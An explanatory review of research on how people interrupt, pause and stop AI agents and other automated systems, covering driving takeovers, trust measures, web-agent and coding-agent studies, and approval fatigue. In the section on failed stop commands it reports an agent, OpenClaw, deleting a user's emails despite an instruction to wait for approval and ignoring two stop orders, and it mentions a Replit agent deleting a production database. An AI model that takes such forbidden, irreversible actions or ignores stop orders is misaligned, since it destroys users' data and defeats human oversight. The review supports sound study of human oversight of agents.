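# How people react when an AI or automated system is paused or stopped

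## Kinds of stop and how reactions to them are measured

People in charge of an automated system sometimes halt it, and sometimes it halts by itself. Either way, a person has to decide what to do with a half-finished task. Researchers have studied that moment for decades in pilots, drivers and factory operators, and more recently in people who use AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, files or a command line. Stopping matters because these tools let an agent take actions. *The Law of Stop* (2026) contrasts agents with chatbots, which only describe actions.

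Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to book a flight to Lisbon and three hotel nights for a conference that starts on 12 May. She watches the browser window as the agent picks a flight, fills in her details and moves on to the hotel, where she sees an arrival date of 12 June. She presses stop, and the cursor halts. The screen doesn't show whether the flight has the wrong month too, whether the agent has already paid for it, or whether the hotel's site received the booking before the halt, so she has to find out.

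Her reaction has several stages, and each can go wrong separately. She has to notice that something is wrong, decide that the problem is worth stopping the work for, and stop the agent. Then she has to understand what state the agent left things in and do whatever is needed by hand, such as cancelling a flight. The next time she needs a ticket, she has to decide how much to trust the agent.

Designers can partly control how hard it is to understand the state a system is in after a stop. An agent could abort at once or finish its current step. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) treats that choice, along with a safe way to roll back recent actions, as part of what makes a stop control effective. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also separates halting an agent from reverting its effects, and assigns reverting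 to whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs. Even they may be unable to reverse the purchase of a plane ticket, since the airline decides whether to refund it.

### How stops differ

It matters who starts the stop. When the traveller presses the button herself, she knows what she objects to, because she is looking at it. If the agent halts because a payment page rejects her card, that is a system-initiated stop, and she may be reading her mail in another window when it happens. She has to discover that the agent has stopped before she can ask why. One would expect more confusion about the cause in that case, and in the first case more doubt about whether stepping in was right. (An approval prompt, at which an agent waits for a person to allow or refuse an action, is also a system-initiated stop.)

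Stops also differ in how long they last. A pause halts a task temporarily so that it can continue later, while a shutdown switches the system off and ends the task. If an agent has spent twenty minutes comparing fares for a traveller and she can only shut it down, she has a reason to ignore a small doubt. With a pause button, she could act on the doubt and lose only a few seconds. The Singapore Consensus recommends a graduated set of controls for agents, starting with throttling and pausing, then isolation, and finally full termination.

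The difference between expected and unexpected stops is easiest to see in cars. Wintersberger, Green and Riener distinguish scheduled transfers of control from imminent ones in *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?* A car that drives itself on motorways has to return control at the exit, and it can warn the driver well in advance, leaving time to put the phone away. Faded lane markings may force a transfer without such notice, so the driver has to work out what has just happened as well as take over the steering.

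SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) defines six levels of driving automation, from none at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. Research on takeovers, in which a person takes over a task from the automation, centres on Level 3. According to *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, a Level 3 car does all the driving under limited conditions, and the driver may attend to something else but must respond to a takeover request within a limited time.

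Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, classify transfers of control in cars by whether the transfer is required, who initiates it, and who is in control afterwards. Braking for an obstacle that the automation missed is mandatory and driver-initiated. Switching off cruise control for the pleasure of driving is optional. If the automation stops steering a moving car, someone else has to steer, so there is little choice about who is in control afterwards. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that there can be moments when neither driver nor automation is in control, but they do not count them as a driving state.

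When an AI agent is paused, usually nobody is doing the task, and for a while this does no harm unless a fare expires or a payment is already in transit. A traveller booking a hotel can therefore interrupt the agent, type that she meant May, and let it continue without taking over, an option that a driver lacks. Some agents also let her finish the booking herself in the same browser; *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* gives OpenAI's browser agent Operator as an example. Returning control to the automation after such an intervention is called a handback, and Wintersberger and colleagues note that few driving studies have looked at it.

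### Supervising a machine

The traveller was exercising what engineers call supervisory control, in which a machine does the work and a person monitors it and steps in when necessary. Engineers borrowed the term from management, where a supervisor directs subordinates and hears back from them at intervals. Sheridan's *Automation* divides the supervisor's job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. The traveller planned and programmed when she wrote her request, and monitored the work by watching the window. When she saw the wrong month, she diagnosed the problem and intervened.

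*The Law of Stop* describes a scale of how closely people monitor a system. At one end, a tool only proposes actions for a person to approve. Further along, a system acts on well-defined subtasks or gives control back when it meets something unexpected. At the far end, it runs continuously, subject only to a human override, in which a person replaces its action or decision with their own. The article places the hardest problems of stopping at this far end, where a person is at most an occasional overseer. Someone who isn't watching may find out what the system did only afterwards.

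To supervise the agent, she needs a mental model, a working idea of what the system does and why. She may believe that the agent copies dates from the conference page but may not know that it pays for each item before starting the next, and that gap causes her trouble once she has pressed stop. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes the same kind of gap in airline cockpits, between what the crew understands and what the automation is set up to do, is doing and will do next. Pilots in this account ask "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something its operator didn't expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect.

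Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly, so they have to infer it from what people say or from the mistakes they make. Sheridan calls the art of doing this "still very primitive" and acknowledges that some people think it cannot be done.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust has a more settled definition than most terms in this field. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of "uncertainty and vulnerability". By "agent" they mean any person or machine that acts on someone's behalf. Both conditions matter, because the traveller would have little need to trust the booking agent if she could check every field before any money moved.

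Reliance is what a person does, whatever they believe about the system, such as leaving an agent running or skipping the confirmation e-mail. Lee and See describe trust as an attitude shaped by beliefs about the system. That attitude shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour if circumstances permit. Often they don't, because an operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People also rely on systems they don't much trust, as when somebody with a full inbox leaves an agent running anyway. So switching an agent back on after an error shows renewed reliance, but does not by itself show renewed trust.

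Calibration is how well trust matches what the system can do. In Lee and See's terms, overtrust leads to misuse and distrust leads to disuse. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Whether a fall in trust after a stop is good or bad therefore depends on how capable the system is.

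Lee and See say trust has high functional specificity when it attaches to particular functions of a system instead of the whole, a concept that suits AI agents well. A traveller who concludes from a stop that the agent is unreliable with dates but good at comparing fares has learned a more useful lesson than one who abandons the agent or ignores the stop. Trust has high temporal specificity when it follows the system's capability from moment to moment, and low temporal specificity when it does so only over the long run.

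### What the measures record, and what they miss

Most studies measure people's reactions by asking about them. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) lists about thirty ways of measuring trust, the most common of which was a scale that researchers had made up for their own study, often with a single question. Such scales make it hard to compare studies. Another problem is that many published questionnaires mix questions about trust as an attitude with questions about trust as an intention to act, according to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*.

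Questionnaires are also awkward for studying reactions to a stop, because the experimenter generally has to pause the task to administer them, which adds another stop. Asking afterwards avoids this, but people may misremember their reactions. As a compromise, some researchers ask people at frequent intervals only whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. In *Trust in Automated Vehicles*, Walker, Forster and colleagues (2024) recommend pairing every questionnaire with a more dynamic measure, and they report that the field still lacks agreement on how to conceptualise trust.

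Interviews can reveal reasons that researchers did not think to include in a rating scale. Woods and Sarter drew on conversations with pilots, instructors and training managers, as well as surveys, incident reports and simulator sessions. But people in interviews give only the reasons they noticed, remember and are willing to share, and the published wording may be the researcher's. Woods and Sarter say that the statements they print are paraphrases.

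Hesitation time, the delay between being able to switch a machine off and trying to do so, can be measured with only a clock but is hard to interpret. A person who waits eight seconds may feel sorry for the machine, be looking for the switch, or be wondering whether the experimenter is serious. Two related measures in Kohn and colleagues' inventory show that interpreting a duration requires an assumption about what the person was doing during it. Researchers take quick acceptance of a machine's recommendation as a sign of trust, but they may also take a slow response to an alarm as a sign of trust, on the theory that overreliance left the person unprepared.

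The standard definition of takeover time is the interval from a takeover request to the start of manual driving (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*), but researchers disagree about when manual driving starts. Some count it from when the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang and colleagues count it from the first conscious input, which studies usually identify by a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal past 10 per cent, although Wintersberger and colleagues suggest 5 per cent for the brake. The same driver can therefore have several takeover times, depending on the measure. Cao, Zhou and colleagues say the lack of standard metrics makes it difficult to combine findings on takeover performance.

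None of these endpoints shows whether the driver understands the traffic. Wintersberger and colleagues therefore distinguish sufficient control, when the driver is physically able to drive, from full control, when the driver has regained awareness of the situation. They complain that few studies include the time needed to reach full control. Average takeover times also hide the slowest drivers, who typically form a long tail in the distribution. Takeover time is measured from the takeover request, so it is undefined when someone steps in unprompted, as the traveller did when she spotted the wrong month.

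Bodily measures record a reaction without questioning the person. Electrodes on the skin detect sweat-gland activity, which increases with strong emotion of any kind and with hard mental work. Heart rate also responds to stress and workload, and the intervals between beats tend to become more even under stress. A jump in either signal at the moment of a stop shows that the person reacted, but not whether the cause was fright, effort or relief. Kohn and colleagues advise against using skin conductance or heart-rate variability as a main measure of trust until researchers have validated them further.

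Usage logs record when people let a system run, approve a step or interrupt. Unlike any laboratory measure, they can cover ordinary work without disturbing it, but they don't record why a user intervened. Kohn and colleagues treat intervention as a sign of distrust strong enough to overcome a reluctance to switch between automatic and manual control, but they add that intervening is also easier when workload is low. A lack of interruptions is even harder to interpret, because a user who never interrupts may trust the agent or may have stopped watching it. Logs also don't show when a user noticed something odd, such as an unlikely date, but let the system continue.

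Summaries of logs lose more information. If a person goes along with a system four times and refuses once, an analyst may report a trust rate of 0.8, which hides the moment of refusal that a study of stops is meant to examine. Kohn and colleagues recommend pairing behavioural measures with self-reports so that researchers can use each to check the other for errors. That seems right, although the two will sometimes disagree, and no third measure is good enough to show which is correct.

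### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the controlled evidence on reactions to a stop comes from aircraft, cars and robots. Direct evidence on AI agents dates mainly from 2025 and 2026, and some recent work that seems relevant is about how the agent reacts, not the person. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), for example, studies interruptions of web agents. The procedure records an agent's complete run on a task, replays it to a set proportion of the way through, inserts a new user message, and lets the agent continue. This is a sensible way to compare agents across short and long tasks, but the user is simulated, so the results cannot show whether a real person would have interrupted at that point or known what to do next.

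Findings about drivers and pilots can inform expectations about agents, but parts of a finding may not apply. Drivers who look away from the road and users who look away from an agent both lose track of what the machine was doing. The driver then has seconds to act, while the user of a paused agent may have hours to reconstruct what it did in the last twenty steps.

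## When and why people interrupt an AI agent

Researchers have begun to record real people using AI agents, because simulated users cannot show when a real person would step in. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people each complete 20 tasks on live websites with the help of an AI agent. The resulting 400 recordings, called CowCorpus, contain more than 4,200 steps, some taken by the agent and some by the person.

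Ten of the tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000. Participants chose the other ten themselves, and more than half of those were searches for information, so mistakes mostly did little harm. The agent, CowPilot, was a browser extension running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It highlighted each action on the page before carrying it out, and participants could let it proceed, pause it, or take over as often as they liked. Few commercial agents make it this easy to stop an action before it happens, so people may intervene at different rates with other agents.

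### Errors, preferences and difficult pages

Many participants said afterwards that they had intervened to correct an error, such as when the agent picked a location filter from a menu before it had finished searching for a product. Sometimes, they said, the agent was repeating a useless action, and they took a few steps to get it moving again.

People also intervened when the agent went against their preferences. The agent might ignore a stated condition, such as shoes under $100, but often the person hadn't stated the preference. Someone who asked for toothpaste might not think to name a brand until the agent started choosing the wrong one. An agent that asked about brands might have prevented that interruption, but a more accurate agent would not have.

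People also helped on pages that the agent handled badly, such as those with drop-down menus or captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Some participants stopped the agent before anything had gone wrong, particularly on tasks that they had already had to repeat because of an earlier error. Guo and colleagues put this behaviour in the same group, although it seems to be of a different kind.

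Those participants were being cautious rather than reacting to a difficult page. Such caution matters most when an action cannot be undone. Guo and colleagues do not report how often each reason came up.

The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how much people did. The text gives 1,476 steps by people, but the averages (1.6 steps per assigned task and 0.9 per chosen task) imply about 500. The lower figure fits the ratios given elsewhere in the paper.

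### Four measures and four styles

Guo and colleagues define an intervention as an unbroken run of steps that the person takes. Suppose the traveller's hotel booking takes ten steps. She corrects the arrival date at step 4 and the departure date at step 5, solves a captcha at step 9, and leaves the rest to the agent. She has intervened twice and taken three steps, and the agent has taken seven.

| Measure | Formula | The traveller's score |
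| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervention frequency | interventions ÷ all steps | 2/10 = 0.2 |
| Intervention intensity | person's steps ÷ agent's steps | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 |
| Normalised position | mean of (step number ÷ length of task) over the person's steps | (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.6 |
| Handback rate | interventions after which the agent acts again ÷ all interventions | 2/2 = 1 |

For a person with many tasks, each sum covers all the tasks before the division, so long tasks count for more. The measures have some limits. If the traveller had left the captcha to the agent and submitted the form herself at step 10, her handback rate would have dropped to 1/2, though she might have been just as willing to share the work. If she had paused the agent, read the page and let it continue, none of the four scores would have changed, because she would have taken no step of her own.

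Guo and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group participants by the four scores. Hands-off users let the agent do almost everything. Takeover users stepped in rarely and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves. Hands-on users also stepped in fairly late, but did so often and took turns with the agent. Collaborative users made short corrections earlier in the task and consistently gave control back to the agent.

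The researcher sets how many groups the algorithm produces, so four was a choice. With 20 participants, the average group has five members. Participants were all aged 20 to 30 and took about an hour to an hour and a half on average, which is too short to show whether a person keeps the same style for months or with a different agent. They could attempt a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so the messiest attempts may be missing.

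### Agents that predict an intervention

If people intervene in regular ways, an agent might anticipate them and ask first. Guo and colleagues trained language models to predict, at each step, whether the person would step in. Their best model was right on 85.3 per cent of the test steps. A model that never predicted an intervention would have scored the same, because people left 85.3 per cent of those steps alone. The reported precision and recall imply that the best model correctly predicted eight of the 37 interventions and raised eight false alarms. The headline improvement of 61.4 to 63.4 per cent is in percentage points and compares the trained models with the same models before training, which were right less than a quarter of the time.

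The researchers then built predictors into the browser agent, so that it asked for input only when it predicted that the user would step in. Users rated this version 36.8 per cent higher on average across six questions on topics such as effort, control and speed. The difference is large, but the comparison is weak. The researchers compared ratings from 16 people, four returning participants and 12 new ones, with earlier ratings of the original agent. Most people therefore rated only one version, and the researchers did not assign versions at random. Returning and new participants did not differ significantly, but with only four people in one group, the test could have missed a substantial difference.

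Guo and colleagues attribute the whole gain to anticipating interventions, because both versions used the same underlying agent. But the new version also asked for confirmation less often, and people may have preferred that. Testing a version that asked equally rarely, but at random moments, would separate the two explanations.

### How interruptions change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on much more usage, but only of the company's programming agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code shows an approval prompt before each action, but users can turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

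People with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5 per cent of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9 per cent. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is cut short by the user.) Anthropic attributes the increase to a change in how people monitor the agent. A newcomer who approves every action can object at the prompt, so rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong.

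This is plausible, but other explanations also fit the two curves. Experienced users may give the agent more to do in each turn. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a prompt from a novice at a task typically sets off about five actions by Claude, and a prompt from an expert about 12. If newcomers to Claude Code were like those novices and long-standing users like those experts, interruptions per 100 actions would fall from 1 to 0.75 with experience, even though interruptions per turn rose. The groups don't match exactly, since a long-standing user can be a novice at a particular task, but the direction of the trend could depend on whether interruptions are counted per turn or per action.

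Experienced users may also take on harder work, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people interrupt more on complex tasks. Anthropic later estimated that the value of the average session rose by 27 per cent between October 2025 and April 2026, but that figure covers all users and does not show whether individuals took on harder tasks with experience. Comparing newcomers and experienced users on tasks of similar difficulty would better separate the effect of experience from that of difficulty.

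Both curves may also rise because of who keeps using the product. They include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published its study in February had averaged about five a day. Such people are unusual, and if they auto-approved and interrupted more than others from their first week, both curves would rise without anybody changing their behaviour. Anthropic found that novices abandoned 19 per cent of sessions that ran into trouble, against 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. This is some indirect evidence that people who struggle drop out, though people who abandon a session may still keep using the product. Following the same accounts from their first session onwards would show whether people change their behaviour.

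The rise in auto-approval is also hard to interpret. It may reflect trust, habituation to approval prompts, or users discovering the setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a newer option in which a classifier checks each action for signs of danger before it runs. The rise predates this option, and letting an agent proceed without asking is a different decision when a classifier is checking its actions.

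I think Anthropic is probably right about part of the change, since a user who has turned off approval prompts has to interrupt to object. But the figures don't show how closely experienced users watch the roughly 91 per cent of turns they don't interrupt.

### Who stops the work, and why

Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and for the stops in 500,000 completed turns. The most common were these:

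| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
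| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

About a third of interruptions fall outside the listed reasons, and several of the listed reasons have little to do with error. A programmer who interrupts because she has seen enough to finish the job, or wants to run the tests herself, may be quite satisfied with the agent, so not every interruption should be counted as distrust. A model inferred these reasons from transcripts, whereas the participants in CowCorpus gave their own, but corrections and missing information are prominent in both.

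Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a less flattering finding, that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification. It covers almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, about 69 per cent of them with Claude Code, from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The two findings can both be true because interruptions are also rare. An agent could ask more often than people interrupt and still ask in only a small minority of turns.

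In these sessions, users interrupted in 4.5 per cent of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for newcomers. They pushed back in another 45.7 per cent, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. So people objected about ten times as often after the agent had finished as while it was working. With code, waiting is usually harmless, because a programmer can discard a bad change before it goes any further. Waiting would be riskier with an agent that books flights. The developers were early adopters, so the rates may differ among other users.

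Some interruptions end the work. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings and found that one of the most common problems was users interrupting and leaving before the agent had produced anything useful.

Better agents seem to need fewer corrections. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark that replays real coding sessions with simulated users, also found that agents that performed better drew fewer corrections. But its simulated users cannot interrupt an agent in the middle of a turn, so this result covers only corrections made after a turn ends.

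### What stops a first-time user from stepping in

A low rate of interruption can also mean that people don't know how to interrupt. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people who had never used an AI agent try two commercial ones, Operator and Manus. Each person thought aloud while spending up to 20 minutes on each of two tasks, chosen from planning a holiday, making slides and budgeting $2,000 for personal development.

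Several participants wanted more control while the agent was running. One asked for "a pause button if it's going off the rails", and another wanted a stop button to limit how long the agent worked on each prompt. Manus did accept new instructions mid-task and displayed a message inviting them, but some participants missed it. Others saw the message but held back because they thought a new prompt might derail the agent or lose its work so far.

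That fear also affected what people did before and after a run. Many treated the first prompt as something they had to get exactly right. When the result was poor, several thought it would be quicker to start again than to ask for changes.

Both agents had a "Take Over" button that gave the user control of the agent's browser. Operator repeatedly prompted people to use it briefly to sign in to Google Slides. Some participants thought they were being asked to take over permanently and make the slides themselves, and one complained that the agent was "throwing the job back at me".

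Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many people did not realise that anything had failed. They blamed the website, their computer's security settings, or themselves, and kept rewording their prompts until the interviewer stepped in. Manus, by contrast, logged its actions faster than people could read them.

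Even so, participants were mostly impressed, so people can evidently like an agent a great deal without knowing how to stop it. Their average usability ratings on a standard questionnaire were generally good to excellent, though the tasks were simple and the researchers had checked beforehand that the agents could do them.

### When the stop command fails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wanted to stop OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini, but could not. She had been using it to sort a small test inbox, and after weeks without trouble she gave it access to her real one. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed.

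The agent began deleting anyway. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* describes screenshots that show a plan to trash everything older than 15 February and not on a list of messages to keep. Yue told the agent not to, but it continued. She gave two stop orders in different words, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, and then ran to the computer and killed the processes. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote in a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. By then the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

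Yue then asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction to wait for approval. It replied that it did and that it had broken the rule. It apologised and saved a stricter version of the rule to its memory file. Yue publicly blamed herself, calling it a "rookie mistake" and saying that weeks of success with the test inbox had made her overconfident.

Yue's explanation is that the real inbox was so large that it filled the agent's working memory. The software then compressed the earlier contents into a summary, a process called compaction, and she says her original instruction was lost. The agent did claim to remember the rule, but it said so after she had reminded it, so the claim is poor evidence that the instruction survived compaction.

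Compaction explains the missing approval rule better than it explains the failed stop orders, which Yue had only just sent. Tom's Hardware reports that commenters told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop" message. If they were right, sending only that word might have worked when her longer messages did not. Few people would guess this in an emergency, since people naturally say more when they are ignored. The press accounts all rest on Yue's own posts and screenshots, and none establishes why her orders failed.

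*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. It separates "no timely intervention" from "intervention or handoff failure" because the people involved could have done different things in each. Yue's case seems to belong to the second kind, since she noticed the problem and acted while the deletion was still going on. By contrast, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's production database in July 2025, he learned of it only after the deletion was complete, so even a perfect stop button would not have helped him.

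Public incident reports show that problems can start well before anyone tries to stop the agent. In some of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, people had stopped supervising while the agent was still performing as expected, much as Yue became less watchful during the weeks when nothing went wrong in her test inbox. The reports can't show how often stop commands fail, because people don't report the ones that work.

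## Why people stop reading repeated requests for approval

Yue had told OpenClaw to wait for her agreement, but that was only an instruction to the model, which could lose it or fail to follow it. An approval prompt is more dependable because ordinary software enforces it. The model proposes an action, such as a shell command, a line of text that makes the computer do something. Before anything runs, the program around the model checks the command against a list of permission rules, which may allow it, block it or require a person's approval. If approval is required, the program pauses the agent and shows the command to the person, who can usually allow it once, allow all similar commands from then on, or refuse. If the person allows it, the program runs the command and returns the output to the model, which proposes its next action.

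A pause for approval protects a user only if she reads the command she is approving. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a failing test. The agent first requests permission to list the files in a folder, and she reads the prompt carefully. The next thirty prompts are for opening files and running tests, all harmless. By then she knows where the "allow" button will appear and that the work continues when she presses it. If the 32nd command deletes a folder, it appears in the same box with the same buttons, so she may approve it without reading it.

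*Making & Breaking Interface Habits* defines an interface habit as a fast, automatic response to a stable cue on the screen, and an approval prompt is a very stable cue. People then stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

A programmer may stop reading repeated requests to approve commands for at least three reasons. Repetition may have dulled her attention to the text, she may have concluded that the commands are nearly always safe and reading them isn't worth her time, or she may simply resent the delay. If her attention has dulled, a prompt that looks different should get her to read again. If she has decided that reading isn't worth her time, the stakes should matter much more than how the prompt looks. If she resents the delay, she will probably look for a way to turn the prompts off.

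### Attention that fades

The best field evidence on habituation, the weakening of a response to a signal that is repeated without consequence, comes from computer security warnings. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, attribute habituation to an automatic process in which the brain compares each new warning with its memory of the first and pays less attention if they match. Schneier, in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, quotes a brain-imaging study in which activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply at only the second exposure.

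Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 102 students, who downloaded and ranked apps from an Android app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app required. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must never accept, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos. At first they rejected 87 per cent of the apps with a forbidden permission. After three weeks, students who always saw the same warning design rejected 55 per cent.

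The students became less likely to reject risky apps even though they saw fewer than five warnings a day. In the researchers' statistical model, each further warning lowered the odds of rejecting a risky app by just under 3 per cent. Over the 71 warnings that an average student saw, the predicted rejection rate fell from 89 to 54 per cent.

Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they might just have learned that the warnings didn't matter. But for a second group the store kept changing the warning's colours, symbols and animation, and these students were still rejecting 76 per cent of risky apps at the end, 21 points more than the first group. Both groups had the same risks and instructions, so the gap is hard to explain except by attention. The second group's fall, from 87 to 76 per cent, could have any of the three causes.

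Habituation can also spread from one message to another. In an online experiment, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019, *The Fog of Warnings*) found that people who had grown used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a security warning that appeared only once, and were less likely to heed it. The effect depended on how alike the two messages looked, and the researchers ruled out general tiredness as the cause. A 2025 journal article with the same main title reports three more experiments and notes that the carry-over is unconscious, so it may occur even in people who can tell the two kinds of message apart. If approval prompts work the same way, our programmer could already be habituated to the first deletion prompt she sees.

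### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

The second explanation is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose 1 per cent of an agent's actions are dangerous, and a checking program shows a warning for 90 per cent of the dangerous actions and 5 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 actions:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Warnings | 90 | 495 | 585 |

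Only 90 of the 585 warnings, about 15 per cent, are real. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV) of the warning:

PPV = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the proportion of actions that are dangerous, s is the proportion of dangerous actions that set off a warning, and f is the proportion of safe actions that do. With the figures above, the PPV is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495) ≈ 0.154.

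The checker is reasonably accurate, but safe actions are so common that a small error rate among them produces most of the warnings. Catching every dangerous action would raise the share of warnings that are correct (the PPV) to only 17 per cent, whereas cutting false alarms from 5 per cent of safe actions to 1 per cent would raise it to 48 per cent.

An ordinary approval prompt does much worse than this checker. It appears for every command of a certain type, safe or not, so s and f are both 1 and the PPV equals p, or 1 per cent. The programmer can't tell from the fact that a prompt appeared whether this command is more dangerous than the last.

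Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous, and a user can always spot the danger by reading a command for ten seconds. She then spends 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, reading for each dangerous command she finds. This is worthwhile if the damage from an average dangerous command would take longer than that to repair. If only one command in 10,000 is dangerous, she spends about 28 hours for each one, which is too long to save a test file but worth it to protect a production database. Whether it is sensible to skip the prompts therefore depends on what the agent can access and how often its commands are dangerous, which she can only guess.

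People answer repeated requests more accurately when they have something to lose. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, showed 1,236 online participants a series of pop-up windows that each offered an inspirational quotation. Participants were told to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed "Unknown". Some could gradually earn up to 50 cents, but lost all of it whenever they accepted a message from "Unknown". Risking this money cut the share of wrong choices by 12 to 14 percentage points. Answering twenty windows before the test instead of one raised the share by 16 points, an effect about as large as that of the money. Both effects may differ in ordinary work, since answering pop-ups was the participants' whole job.

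Busse and colleagues also repeated an experiment from *Harder to Ignore?*, by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, in which participants had to notice that the text in a familiar window had changed. The original experiment found a threefold drop in the proportion who responded to the change as repetition increased. The drop was smaller in the repeat, where 28 of 99 people responded after one window and 14 of 94 after twenty. Most people missed the change even with almost no repetition. The median time spent on the last window before the change fell from 9.3 seconds to 2.

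### Doctors and medication alerts

Many hospital prescribing systems interrupt a doctor with an alert when a drug might harm the patient, which the doctor can follow or override. These alerts are mostly false. Across health systems, doctors overrode 49 to 96 per cent of drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87 per cent, according to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*.

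A high override rate can be reasonable when most alerts don't matter. The same review describes a hospital whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92 per cent of which were later found to be clinically insignificant. A doctor there who overrode all of those alerts and no others would have had an override rate of 92 per cent, higher than the median. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with a quarter of the alerts. Some false alarms have ordinary causes. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists an alert that is meant to make hospital staff check an admitted patient's home medicines, but that also fires when an outpatient doctor opens the record.

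Doctors respond differently to more selective alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break down these drugs. Doctors accepted 63 per cent of the alerts, and the rate was the same in 2024 as in 2020, so there is no sign that they became less willing to accept them over time. The paper's counts also imply that doctors accepted 96 per cent of alerts for patients with no record of taking such a drug, but only 40 per cent for patients who had taken one. Doctors seem to have been using judgement, though a patient who has taken a drug before can still be harmed by it. Some of the difference may also come from the mix of specialties, since emergency doctors accepted nearly all their alerts and family and internal medicine doctors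 accepted about half.

Doctors sometimes have sensible reasons for overriding alerts. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, and the reason they selected most often was that they planned to repeat the measurement. However, picking a reason from a list can also become a habit.

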